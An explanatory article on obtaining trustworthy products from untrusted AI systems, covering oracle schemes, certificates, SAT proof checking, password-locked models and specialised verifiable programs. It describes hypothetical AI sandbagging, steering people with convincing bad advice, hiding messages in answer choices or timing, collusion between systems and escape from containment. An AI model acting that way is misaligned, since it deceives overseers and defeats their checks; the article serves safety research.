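# Obtaining specialised, trustworthy capabilities from AI systems that are not trusted

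## The problem and where it comes from

Capability extraction means using an AI system to obtain a useful product that people can rely on without relying on the system's goals. The product may be an answer, a program, a proof, a smaller AI model or a piece of knowledge. AI safety researchers study the subject because a system may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its users do not share, and nobody may be able to tell. A capable enough system could recognise a test and behave well until the test is over. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, call a model untrusted when it is so capable that nobody can rule out strategic misalignment of this kind. They call a model trusted when its users are confident that it is not hiding misalignment from their tests, typically because it is too weak to do so. Both terms describe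 what people know about a model, so an untrusted system may be entirely benign, and an extraction method has to work whether it is or not.

Suppose a chess club asks an untrusted AI system for a fast chess program. The club wants source code that runs on an ordinary laptop, answers any position with a legal move within one second, and wins most of its games against an engine the club already owns. The AI system is the producer, the code is the product, and the list of requirements is the specification. The checker is whatever accepts or rejects the code. In this example, it is a script that plays a thousand timed games between the new program and the old engine, perhaps together with a club member who reads the code.

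The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the verdict to be reliable. It includes the specification, the match script, the script's version of the rules of chess, the clock, the old engine, the compiler, the operating system and the hardware. If the script relies on the new program to report who won, the thousand games are worthless as evidence. If the club lets the untrusted system write the script too, somebody has to check the script before relying on its results.

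### Why an answer that looks good is weak evidence

The club could instead have asked for advice, move by move, and judged each move by eye. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes an experiment on this situation. A player receives advice from an oracle, a system that can act on the world only by sending messages. The oracle is far stronger than the player, and it either always aims for the player to win or always aims for the player to lose. The player knows the odds of each but not which oracle is present, and a friendly oracle is unlikely enough that ignoring all the advice works better than following all of it. It is an open question whether the player can do better still by following only some of the advice. The paper suggests training players and oracles together by machine learning, then observing how likely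 a friendly oracle must be before the player starts to use its advice.

A hostile oracle that recommends obvious blunders gives itself away, so it has to steer the game towards positions where a move looks strong but turns out to be a mistake several moves later. Whether a move looks good depends on how people see the board, so the oracle needs a model of the people as well as skill at chess. Miller and colleagues point out that other researchers had already adapted the chess system AlphaZero to predict, with some success, when human players will make a significant mistake. A friendly oracle also has difficulty convincing people, because perfect endgame play often looks strange to them and a hostile oracle can copy any words a friendly one uses to defend a strange move.

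A product's good appearance can be weak evidence that it is sound when its producer is skilled and hostile. A reader who sees that a product looks good should multiply the odds that it is sound by the share of sound products that look good, divided by the share of unsound products that look good. Suppose, with invented figures, that the odds start even, 95 per cent of sound programs look good, and the producer can make 90 per cent of unsound ones look good. The reader's confidence then rises from 50 per cent to about 51. If only 70 per cent of sound programs look good, because the best ones look odd, confidence should instead fall to about 44 per cent. Passing a check that 95 per cent of sound programs and 1 per cent of unsound ones pass would raise it from 50 per cent to about 99. A producer that is good at predicting human judgement raises the share of unsound products that look good, so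 the checks worth having are those that few unsound products pass, however well the producer understands the checker.

Requests differ greatly in how easily an AI system could fake a good answer. Tor Økland Barstad, who wrote a series of posts on the subject in 2022, describes a scale in *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system with at least human ability in every area). A proof of a mathematical conjecture is at one end because it is very hard to fake. Source code for a safe superintelligence is at the other, because an extremely capable system could supply something that looked helpful and a human reader could not easily tell it from the real thing. One commenter doubted this and suggested that people might be so far from a solution that nothing would look helpful, or that only something completely wrong would. Barstad replied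 that developers keep adjusting a system until its output looks like what they want, so training itself favours convincing output, but he accepted the commenter's second possibility as a major worry.

Relying blindly on an oracle can still be rational when there is little to lose. Miller and colleagues give the example of a prize behind one of *N* doors, where the player has one guess and no information. Following the oracle improves the player's odds whenever the chance that it is friendly exceeds 1/*N*. Most requests that would justify using a very powerful system are different, because acting on a bad answer can leave users worse off than getting no answer.

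### Three ways to fail

The chess program may lose, take too long or make illegal moves, and a thousand games will expose any such fault that occurs often. Faults in the specification are harder to catch. A program tuned to exploit one weakness of the club's old engine would meet every stated requirement but disappoint its owners against any other opponent. John Maxwell raised this problem in a comment on Barstad's post. He cited the view that finding the right specification is among the biggest challenges in formal methods, the branch of computing that proves properties of software, and he thought this task especially hard to hand over to an unfriendly AI.

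A program can also meet the specification and still contain hidden behaviour, meaning behaviour that appears only on inputs the checks are unlikely to cover. The club's program might play a thousand games normally and then, after one rare sequence of opening moves, lose on purpose or delete files. In a December 2010 post, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the general difficulty that a correct product may still be unsafe to use. A program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies might also be a destructive AI. A valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, might carry an encoded threat meant to give the proof's producer more influence over its readers.

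Or the producer may have held back, either by delivering a weaker program than it could have written or by replying that no program so fast can play so well. The match script cannot detect this, because it compares the program with the specification, not with the best program the producer could have written. How much this matters depends on the request. A club that receives a decent program instead of an excellent one has lost only the difference in quality. But if people ask a system to look for flaws in a safety design and it reports none, that report is all they receive, and they have no way to check it.

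Christiano's post contains an early attempt to deal with withholding. He imagined a filter between the system and its users that lets through only one bit, which tells them whether the system has supplied a proof that an automatic checker accepts. The users ask for a proof of length 1, then of length 2, and so on until the answer is "yes". They then ask whether a proof of that length begins with 0, and continue digit by digit until they have the whole proof. The system never chooses which valid proof comes out, and it cannot obtain a false "yes". It can still cause a false "no", which Christiano proposed to deter by destroying any system that failed to find a proof when it could have. Commenters replied that many such systems might each accept destruction for a shared gain later, or that a system might expect to undo the punishment once it had taken control. Christiano at first defended the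 scheme, then added a note that it does not work at all and referred readers to two of the commenters. The problem lay in the threat rather than in the filter or the proof checker, because nobody knew how to prove what the system would do in response to it.

### Extraction and alignment

Aligning a system means giving it the right goals. If that succeeded, and people could know that it had, they could trust everything the system produced. Extraction leaves the system as it is, so people have to establish trust in each product separately. Even if a chess program passes every check, the club has no reason to trust the next thing the same system writes. Barstad compares alignment to cutting carbon emissions and extraction to research on geoengineering, and he would much prefer the first superintelligent system to be aligned from the start. In the introduction to his series *AGI-assisted Alignment*,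 he argues for studying extraction anyway because alignment may still be unsolved when such a system arrives, and because even people who believe they have solved it may want a further layer of assurance.

The two projects overlap when people ask an untrusted AI for an aligned system. In another 2010 post, *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano considered putting an unfriendly AI in a box and asking it to make a friendly one. He had to assume, optimistically, that researchers would already have a class of systems whose friendliness a machine could verify. Without such a class, the request falls at the bad end of Barstad's scale.

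### Where the idea comes from

K. Eric Drexler traces his version of the problem to about 1990, when he outlined strategies for managing untrustworthy AI systems to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who then chaired his doctoral committee. Minsky suggested that he write them up, which he did some twenty-five years later in *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015). The paper describes a situation in which AI systems can improve themselves rapidly and without a fixed limit, their workings are opaque, outside pressures guarantee that people will use them anyway, and no full solution to the dangers is ready. Drexler proposed producing a learner with almost no knowledge and teaching it a single field. He hoped that such specialists would give people more time, and that people might then apply them to the problem of managing superintelligence.

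The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already suggested, in a passage of *Superintelligence* (2014) that Barstad quotes, asking an oracle questions whose answers are difficult to find but easy to verify. For example, finding a proof may take more insight than any human has, but a simple mechanical procedure can check it. He also suggested asking whether the oracle could see a significant flaw in a proposed AI design, and whether it could explain the flaw in twenty words or less.

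Stuart Armstrong worked in more detail on this kind of word limit, which defends against the message itself. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) observed in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that an oracle in a perfect box still affects the world through its answers. They assumed the worst case, in which at least one possible output would eventually lead to the oracle's release and the oracle would choose it. Their low-bandwidth oracle may answer only from a short list that people have drawn up in advance and believe to be safe, in the extreme case "yes" and "no". Answers that are each within the limit can still be dangerous in combination. If five bits is the longest message that people are confident is safe, a question with 1,024 possible answers needs ten, and two oracles that each supply half could together compose a dangerous message.

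A short answer can still be false. To make answers truthful, Armstrong and O'Rourke relied on reward, as in their other design, the counterfactual oracle. On rare, randomly chosen occasions, nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system scores it once the facts are known. On all other occasions the oracle receives no reward. The reward is therefore *R* = *I* × *S*, where *I* is 1 if the answer stayed hidden and 0 otherwise, and *S* is a scoring rule that honest estimates maximise. An oracle that aims only to maximise *R* gains nothing by manipulating its readers, because it gets no reward when anyone reads its answer. The argument depends mainly on the oracle having only that aim. Armstrong and O'Rourke modelled it that way, but this field defines an untrusted system as one whose aims nobody can vouch for.

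Barstad's series proposed asking AI systems for programs instead of answers. He argued that people may come to trust a specialised program that they can read and test, even if they do not trust the system that wrote it, and may then use such programs to help verify others. He did not claim to have a watertight plan, and he acknowledged that many of the ideas had appeared elsewhere. He wrote the posts as a dialogue with an imaginary friend, who objects that combining many partial safeguards does not show that the whole process is safe, and that such complicated and vague proposals are hard to criticise. Barstad agreed that these were good points.

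The most recent branch uses distillation, which trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In 2025 *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discussed how distillation might remove or detect misalignment, and rated such techniques mildly to moderately promising. They are attractive partly because copying what a model has learned is much cheaper than training it the first time. Prasanna and colleagues, also at Redwood, describe a "double bind" for a misaligned teacher with a weaker student. If the misalignment passes to the student, the student may hide it less well, which gives people evidence against the teacher. If it does not pass, people gain a more capable model that they can still trust. Neither benefit follows if the student inherits both the misalignment and enough ability to conceal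 it. Prasanna and colleagues have tested the two halves of this argument separately, with artificial stand-ins for misalignment, but present the double bind itself only as a conceptual argument.

### The assumption of containment

Most of these proposals assume that the producer is contained while it works, so that it can affect the world only through the product it hands over. Christiano imagines the producer as a genie in a bottle. Barstad's imaginary friend lists several ways the system might break out of its box, and Barstad then asks the friend to suppose that it cannot do so by any direct route. He also opens his series with a warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, that a sufficiently powerful system with even a moderate channel to the outside would not find it difficult to gain overpowering capabilities. Drexler asked for a different condition, so that nobody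 would have to apply his methods against an opponent. Either the ability to improve AI systems should arrive before the systems become dangerous agents, or developers should be able to go back to an earlier, harmless version and continue from there.

Checks on an AI's output give no protection if the AI can act in other ways. In a comment on Barstad's post, Maxwell wrote that he thought the biggest problem with the plan was the difficulty of building the box that would contain the AI. Christiano's own scheme also needed secure containment, but he added a disclaimer that he did not think boxing an AI was a good idea. He studied the subject partly because people might have little control over when a dangerous system becomes possible.

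## Answers that are hard to find and easy to check

People can accept some answers from an untrusted system after checking the answers themselves. To find out whether 8,051 is prime, a person working alone has to try one possible divisor after another. If an AI system replies that 8,051 = 83 × 97, a single multiplication shows that it is not prime. This check doesn't depend on whether the system is trustworthy or how it found the factors. The factors are a certificate, meaning extra data supplied with an answer to make it easy to check. The gap in difficulty between finding factors and checking them grows with larger numbers. No publicly known method can factor a well-chosen 600-digit number on ordinary computers in a practical time, but a laptop can multiply the factors in a fraction of a second.

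The answer "prime" needs another kind of certificate, because a list of all the failed divisions would be as long as the search. Mathematicians have found short certificates for primality, but for many other problems nobody knows a short certificate for "there is no solution". In such cases, computer scientists either question the producer further or accept a certificate that is long but simple.

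### Questioning the producer

Blum and Kannan (1989) developed program checking in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*. A checker tests whether a program's output is correct for one input, and it may run the program on several related inputs to do so. A grant summary on Grantome contrasts this with formal verification, which proves before a program runs that it is correct on all inputs. A checker gives only a probabilistic guarantee about the input at hand, but it can do so even when the program is faulty.

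A standard example is deciding whether two networks have the same structure, which means that relabelling the nodes of one can turn it into the other. If an AI system claims that networks *G* and *H* have the same structure, the relabelling is the certificate. If it claims that they differ, the checker can test the claim by tossing a coin in secret, copying *G* on heads or *H* on tails, shuffling the copy's labels at random, and asking which network the copy came from. When *G* and *H* differ, a capable system can always answer correctly. When they have the same structure, the shuffled copy contains no information about the coin, so the system can only guess, and its chance of being right in twenty rounds out of twenty is about one in a million.

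The system can still lose the game on purpose, and then people learn nothing. But as long as the coin stays secret, it has almost no chance of convincing them that two identical structures differ. Many other program checkers rely on the program answering each question the same way regardless of earlier questions. The coin game does not need this condition, which an AI system that remembers earlier questions could violate.

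### A random test for a long calculation

Suppose an AI system multiplies two large square matrices (tables of numbers), *A* and *B*, and returns *C* as their product. Freivalds' test checks *C* without repeating the multiplication. The checker draws a random list *r* of zeros and ones. It multiplies *B* by *r* and then *A* by the result, which gives *A*(*Br*), and separately computes *Cr*. If *C* is the true product, the two results agree for every *r*, so any difference shows that *C* is wrong.

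For a small case, let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the system returns 51 in place of 50. Only four lists *r* are possible:

| *r* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | error missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | error caught |
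| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | error caught |

A random *r* catches this error half of the time, and any other wrong product at least half of the time. To see why, let *D* = *AB* − *C*, and suppose that *D* has a nonzero entry *d* in row *i* and column *j*. Entry *i* of *Dr* is then *d* × *r*ⱼ plus terms that do not involve *r*ⱼ. Whatever those terms add up to, at most one of the two possible values of *r*ⱼ can make the entry zero, so each trial misses the error with probability at most 1/2. The probability that 20 independent trials all miss it is at most 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

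The test saves more work as the matrices get larger. The schoolbook method of multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns takes 10¹² multiplications. One trial multiplies a matrix by a list three times, using 10⁸ multiplications each time, so 20 trials take 6 × 10⁹, less than a hundredth of the work. There are faster ways to multiply matrices, but for large matrices the test still takes less work than any known method.

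The guarantee holds for every wrong *C*, even one chosen to fool the checker, as long as the system chose it without knowing *r*. A system that knew *r* in advance could place its errors where *r* is zero. The system must therefore hand over *C* before the checker draws *r*, and the source of random numbers must be part of the trusted base. A system with unlimited attempts could also submit wrong products until one passed. Doubling the number of trials to 40 reduces its chance of success on each attempt to about one in a trillion.

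### Proofs from SAT solvers

SAT solving has used the same division of labour on a very large scale for years. A SAT solver is a program that takes a formula with true-or-false variables and looks for values that make it true. The formula is a list of clauses, such as "*x*₁ or not *x*₂", and at least one alternative in each clause must hold. Engineers use solvers to verify hardware designs, and mathematicians use them to settle questions about finite patterns.

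If the solver finds suitable values, those values are the certificate. If there are none, a short certificate may not exist. The solver instead records its reasoning as a list of new clauses ending in the empty clause, which no values can satisfy. *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (Szeider, 2026) gives an example with three variables and six clauses. Two of the clauses are "*x*₁ or *x*₂ or *x*₃" and "*x*₁ or *x*₂ or not *x*₃". Since *x*₃ is either true or false, the solver can add "*x*₁ or *x*₂". Its next line is "*x*₁" alone. To check that line, the checker assumes that *x*₁ is false. Then "*x*₁ or *x*₂" forces *x*₂ to be true, which contradicts another original clause, "*x*₁ or not *x*₂", so *x*₁ has to be true. Two more lines lead to "not *x*₁", which contradicts "*x*₁", so the formula has no solution.

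Researchers had built solvers that were themselves formally verified, but these were slower than the best ordinary solvers, which rely on low-level code that is extremely difficult to prove correct (Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp, *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking*, 2016). The common proof format, DRAT, also made the output harder to check, because it lists the new clauses but not the earlier clauses that justify them. The checker has to search for those earlier clauses, and a program that searches quickly is complicated.

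Cruz-Filipe and colleagues moved the search out of the checker. Their format gives hints with each new clause, listing which earlier clauses to use and in what order. A complete checker for it takes only 25 lines of Python. A faster version in C verified the proofs for 280 competition problems in about 14 minutes. The standard DRAT checker needed more than a day, although the comparison leaves out the work of preparing the hints. They also described the procedure in Coq, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, proved there that it accepts only valid refutations, and extracted a working checker from it. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) introduced LRAT, a format with hints that covers every technique in the leading solvers. A verified LRAT checker was almost as fast as the unverified DRAT checker, and sometimes faster.

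These checkers soon had an enormous proof to check, which solved the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, where the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third (3² + 4² = 5²). The problem is whether the whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a complete triple. The mathematician Ronald Graham had offered $100 for a solution. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, showed that such a division exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but not for the numbers from 1 to 7,825.

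A computer can check a suitable division of the first 7,824 numbers in a second. To prove the impossibility result, Heule and colleagues had to split the problem into a million cases, which took about two days to solve on a cluster with 800 processor cores. The proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. It was too large to share even when compressed to 14 terabytes, so they published 68 gigabytes of data from which other people could regenerate it. They also had to check that the million cases covered every possibility, and that the simplified formula they solved was a legitimate substitute for the original. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues later confirmed the proof with their verified checker, except for the simplification step, which *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* then covered.

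Solving the problem took about 35,000 hours of processor time, and checking the proof took about 16,000. Although the check took a lot of computation, it was easy in the sense that each step is elementary and the program that confirms the steps is small enough for people to prove correct.

Storing such proofs is also a burden, and Szeider found in August 2026 that the link to the 68 gigabytes no longer worked. *Happy Ending* (2024) proves that every set of 30 points in the plane, no three of them in a line, contains an empty hexagon. Its solver avoided the need for storage by passing the proof to a verified checker while still running. Szeider repeated this computation and fed 174 terabytes of certificates into Lean, another program for checking mathematical proofs, without saving any of them. The result is a theorem that other proofs in Lean can use. However, on one certificate of 276 megabytes,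 the method took about 15 times as much processor time as the fastest verified checker that Szeider considered.

Szeider sorts the parts of such a system by the damage a fault in each could do. A part is trusted if a fault in it can lead to a false theorem, and adversarial if a fault can at most make the check fail. The solver and everything it writes are adversarial. The trusted parts are Lean's core, its compiler and runtime, and the code that reads the incoming proof. An untrusted AI system could replace the solver without adding to the trusted parts, provided it could not tamper with the computer that runs the check.

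People also need to know that the formula expresses the problem they care about, because a valid proof about the wrong formula is useless. Heule and colleagues wrote their formula with a program of only 19 lines of C, so a person can inspect it. Szeider instead translates the problem into a formula inside Lean, with a proof that the translation is faithful, so people only have to confirm that the theorem is the one they meant.

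### How much choice a correct answer leaves

If a check accepts exactly one answer, the producer can only decide whether to give it. When *k* answers would pass, the producer can choose among them, and its choice can carry log₂(*k*) bits of information, or three bits if there are eight acceptable answers. The producer could use this choice to send a message or to give the answer that suits it best.

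Every whole number above 1 has only one set of prime factors, so if people ask for the primes in increasing order, *k* is 1 and the producer controls no bits. Asking for any divisor other than 1 and the number itself can give the producer a choice. A product of ten different primes has 1,022 such divisors, so the producer would control almost ten bits.

Graph colouring leaves the producer far more room to hide a message. The task is to colour each node of a network so that no two linked nodes share a colour. Suppose the network is a chain of 801 nodes and there are three colours. The first node can have any of the three, and each later node can have either of the two that its predecessor lacks, so there are 3 × 2⁸⁰⁰ valid colourings. By choosing among them, the producer controls about 802 bits, enough for 100 characters of ordinary text. The Pythagorean problem leaves even more room. Heule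 and colleagues found a valid way to split the numbers up to 7,824 into two groups that fixes the placement of only 4,925 of them. The other 2,899 can go in either group, so a producer could hide about 360 characters in an answer that passes the check.

Whether hidden bits do harm depends on what receives them. A 174-terabyte certificate could contain almost any message, but in Szeider's arrangement only the checker reads it, and people receive only a verdict. This is close to the one-bit filter Christiano imagined in 2010. Christiano's filter had the further feature that it reported its verdict after exactly ten minutes, however quickly the system replied. Without this delay, people who could time a reply to the nearest second within those ten minutes could get about nine bits from the timing alone.

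Christiano wanted to release a whole answer without letting its producer choose which one. The digit-by-digit method needs a great many questions, and *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* also sketches a quicker one. The users add random conditions, each satisfied by half of all possible answers. If there are *N* valid answers, about *N*/2ᵏ of them survive *k* conditions, so when *k* is close to log₂(*N*), only one or two remain, selected by chance. Christiano estimated that about 80 questions would be enough to extract a proof a trillion symbols long.

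The producer regains some choice if it can pretend to have found nothing. If the users are willing to draw new conditions after each failure, up to 15 times, the producer can withhold answers until one suits it. This lets it choose among as many as 16 answers, which gives it control of up to four bits. Christiano relied on punishment to prevent this, and that was the part of his scheme that failed. He also noted that removing the producer's choice does not help if nearly every valid answer is dangerous. For example, most cures for cancer might also wipe out humanity.

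Another way to leave only one acceptable answer is to ask for the shortest one. People would then have to check that no shorter answer exists, which can be much harder than checking the answer itself. One commenter on Christiano's post observed that even if a system supplied the shortest proof of the Riemann hypothesis, there would probably be no reasonably short proof that it was the shortest.

### Certificates that an answer is the best

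For some problems, the producer of an answer can prove that no better answer exists. Suppose a workshop makes *x* units of one product and *y* units of another, and wants to maximise its profit, 3*x* + 2*y*. Limits on labour, material and machine time require that *x* + *y* ≤ 4, *x* + 3*y* ≤ 6 and *x* ≤ 3, and neither quantity can be negative. An AI system proposes *x* = 3 and *y* = 1. The workshop can easily confirm that this plan respects every limit and earns 11. But a check of the limits alone would also accept *x* = 3 and *y* = 0, which earns only 9.

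To show that 11 is the maximum, the system supplies a multiplier for each limit, here 2, 0 and 1. Doubling the first limit gives 2*x* + 2*y* ≤ 8. Adding the third limit, *x* ≤ 3, gives 3*x* + 2*y* ≤ 11. No permitted plan can earn more than 11, so the proposed plan is the best. If the system offered the plan worth 9 instead, it could not supply multipliers proving that 9 was the maximum, because valid steps cannot lead to a false limit.

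An imperfect certificate is still useful. Multiplying the first limit by 3 gives 3*x* + 3*y* ≤ 12, and since *y* is not negative, 3*x* + 2*y* cannot exceed 12. A workshop with only this certificate would know that a plan worth 11 was at most 1 short of the best. Problems like this, where the goal and all the limits are weighted sums, are called linear programs. Whenever a linear program has a best solution, there are multipliers that prove it is the best.

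For other problems, a short certificate may exist only in some cases. If a network contains four nodes that are all linked to one another, those four nodes are proof that three colours are not enough. But some networks need four colours without containing any such group, and then the certificate may have to be a long proof of the kind that SAT solvers produce. The Pythagorean proof, which certifies that no successful division can extend beyond 7,824, is an extreme example.

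Nobody knows how to write this kind of certificate for many of the things people might ask an untrusted AI system for, including the chess club's program.

### Drawing out withheld effort

Where no such certificate exists, people can set several producers the same task and reward only the best result. The chess club could ask five AI systems for a program, let the programs play one another and keep the winner. Holding back then works only if all five systems do it. Suppose, for illustration, that each system holds back with probability 1/2. If they decide independently, all five hold back only about 3 per cent of the time. If they are copies of one model, they may all decide the same way, and the figure could be as high as 50 per cent.

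Different systems might also coordinate, as commenters on Christiano's post warned. One argued that the systems would not need to communicate or share goals, because each could predict that the others were in the same position and settle on the same plan. Another imagined systems that wanted paperclips, staples and buckets all working to free a new system built to produce some of each. Christiano agreed that such coordination would defeat his scheme if it were possible, and said he needed systems that valued the immediate reward more than anything they could gain by taking control later. The argument is about imagined systems, but it gives a reason to prefer competitors with different designs and training, and with goals as different as possible.

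Another option for developers who can train the model is elicitation, which means training it to use abilities that it does not show. Experiments in 2023 and 2024 gave encouraging results, but the models were far weaker than the leading systems of 2026, so the figures do not measure what would work on those systems.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password. Each model's performance with the password showed how much ability there was to recover. The main experiments used models with about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and covered programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explanations of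 faults in code.

On tasks with long written answers, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, but multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. Demonstrations from one subject usually restored performance in the others, even when each subject had its own password. Poor demonstrations worked less well. After training on demonstrations from a weaker model, the locked model outperformed that model but often stayed well below its own performance with the password.

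Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations. The model attempts a problem, and training reinforces the correct attempts. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining faults, but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reinforce. When the locked model produced random text, the method failed completely.

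These results matter most for requests whose answers people can check, because reinforcement learning needs a way to recognise a good answer. Training on demonstrations needs somebody who can already produce one. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that elicitation may be unreliable when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of any human demonstrator, which is when people would most want an untrusted system's help. They also note that a password is a simple rule, and that real models might hide abilities for more complicated reasons or produce too few good attempts for training to reinforce. In a test with very small models, those that learned the password rule from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those that learned it afterwards.

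In an earlier study, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested how much capability an often-mistaken supervisor can draw out of a model. They trained strong models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on answers produced by much weaker models, mistakes included. The weak model stood in for a human supervisor, and the strong one for a system more capable than people. Burns and colleagues hoped the strong model could already do the task, so that even flawed answers would be enough to show it which task to do.

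They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Here the student is the strong model after training on the weak model's answers, and the ceiling is the same strong model after training on correct answers. If the weak model scores 60 per cent, the student 70 and the ceiling 80, the student has recovered half of the gap between the weak model and the ceiling.

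The students almost always did better than their supervisors, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. Adding a term to the training objective that reinforced the student's own confident answers raised the typical share recovered from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent for the weakest supervisor and the strongest student. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the weakest supervisors and more than 40 per cent from supervisors close to their own strength. Training in stages, with each model supervising a slightly stronger one, improved the chess results. The students did worst at predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, usually recovering only about 10 per cent of the gap. Developers use this task to train chatbots.

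When the gap between the models was large, students often improved at first and then got worse as they learned to copy their supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues expected this problem to be more serious with human supervisors, because a future model will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including when they are wrong. Their test may also have been too easy, because the weak supervisors were drawing out abilities that the strong models already had examples of in their training text, where people performed similar tasks well. A model with abilities beyond those of any person would have no such examples to learn from, and its knowledge might be harder to elicit.

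## Asking for a specialised program instead of an answer

Nobody knows how to attach a short certificate to a good chess move, a weather forecast or a medical diagnosis. For tasks like these, Barstad proposed asking for a program that produces the answers. He called this a specialised transparent verifiable program, or STV, and regarded the three properties as matters of degree.

A program is specialised if it handles a narrow range of tasks, ideally one type of task with input in one fixed format. If the task needs something like reasoning, that reasoning should be confined to the task and kept separate from the program's other components. The program is transparent if it is no harder to understand than necessary. Its code should consist of small modules and come with diagrams, plain descriptions and tools that show how it processes an input. A neural network, whose workings people cannot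 easily read, may serve as a component if the surrounding code restricts what it does. The program is verifiable if people can confirm how it behaves, for example by proving facts about it, testing each module, or comparing the whole program's output with real data that the producer never saw.

### Why ask for a chess program and not a chess move

Suppose a member of the chess club reaches a difficult position in an important match and asks the system for a move. A hostile system can then target that one answer and look for the bad move this player will find most convincing. If the club had asked for a chess program a month earlier, the system would have had to write it before anyone knew the position. A program that plays badly in general loses its test games. To pass them and still do harm, it has to treat some positions differently, which usually takes extra code. Barstad compared this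 to a calculator with special circuitry for 237 + 418, which would look suspicious to anyone who opened it.

Barstad also thought that people might understand a program written for human readers more easily than the moves it recommends. A superintelligent system should be able to write much clearer code than people can, so he would treat obscure code from such a system as a warning. That inference depends on knowing how capable the system is. Barstad accepted in a comment that a system might pretend to be less capable than it is, in which case people could mistake its obscure code for its best effort.

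AI systems can now write complete chess programs. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (Acher and Jézéquel, 2026) studies 34 of them, written by two commercial coding agents in 17 programming languages. Chess has an exact test for whether a program implements the rules correctly. The program counts every possible sequence of moves of a given length from a position, and people compare the count with published figures. From the starting position there are 20 sequences of one move, 400 of two and 8,902 of three. Playing strength takes longer to measure because it requires many games against opponents of known rating.

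The agents also tested their own programs without being asked, but they overestimated the programs' playing strength by 200 to 1,100 rating points because they played too few games and allowed too little thinking time per move. A program overrated by 200 points would score only about 24 per cent against an opponent that appeared to be its equal. Acher and Jézéquel also found a few programs that called an existing chess library instead of implementing the game. The club's match script would not detect this, but a member would see it on reading the code.

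Even in chess, requiring transparency reduces performance, because nobody has written readable rules that judge positions as well as the neural networks in the strongest engines. Barstad's imaginary friend raises the general form of this objection. Early AI researchers tried to write down expert knowledge as explicit rules, and the resulting systems could not cope with the complexity of the real world. Barstad replies that people wrote those systems and that a superintelligent author could supply far more rules and better ones, though he calls his optimism a gut feeling. It is also unclear how many useful tasks a narrow program can perform before it becomes as general, and as hard to verify, as the system that wrote it.

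### Programs that generate programs

The club could also ask for a program that takes the rules of any board game and writes another program to play that game. Barstad called an ordinary STV an "answer-generator" and a program like this an "answer-generator-generator". The club could test the generator on draughts, Othello, and games that its members invent after receiving it. For sabotage to affect only chess, the generator would have to recognise the rules of chess and respond with a faulty program.

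Generators also let people divide the work. The untrusted system might write only a description of each module, and other programs, obtained separately, would turn the descriptions into code. The system would then have less control over details where a fault could go unnoticed. Barstad suggested translating code into a description and back several times, with a different program doing each step. If the code's behaviour changes, either a translator has made a mistake or a description is incomplete.

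Barstad's most ambitious example is a program that builds a simulation of an animal's brain from its DNA, without having been given direct information about brains. People could test the same program on its predictions about the gut or the inside of a flower. He warned that such simulations might be conscious and might suffer. The example also shows two drawbacks of this indirect approach. A generator that covers so many subjects is hardly specialised any more, and people have to check how it works as well as what it generates.

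### From answers people can check to answers they cannot

If people could easily check every answer, they would have little need to trust the program. Barstad proposes testing a program on tasks where people can check its outputs, then using it on tasks where they can't. For example, people can compare a program's predictions with the results of past experiments, but they may have no safe way to test whether its design for a molecular machine would work as intended.

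Chess provides a simple case. Computers have solved every position with seven or fewer pieces, so anyone can look up the correct result. Suppose the club tests its program on thousands of these endings, finds no mistakes, and concludes that the program also judges positions with 20 pieces well. That conclusion needs four premises:

- The published solutions are correct.
- The club chose a fair sample of endings, and the system could not predict which ones.
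- Whatever makes a program good at endings also makes it good at crowded positions.
- The program handles both kinds of position in the same way.

Careful work can make the solutions and the sample reliable, but the other premises are doubtful here, even with perfect test results. Crowded positions require attacking and defensive skills that seven-piece endings hardly test, so an honest program could play endings flawlessly and middlegames badly. A dishonest program could count the pieces to tell whether anyone could check its answer.

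The inference from tested to untested inputs is much safer for a program that multiplies whole numbers by the schoolbook method. People can test it on four-digit numbers and use it on numbers with 400 digits, because the rules of multiplication are the same at any length. Reading the code matters at least as much as testing it, since a reader can see from a dozen lines that one loop handles numbers of every length.

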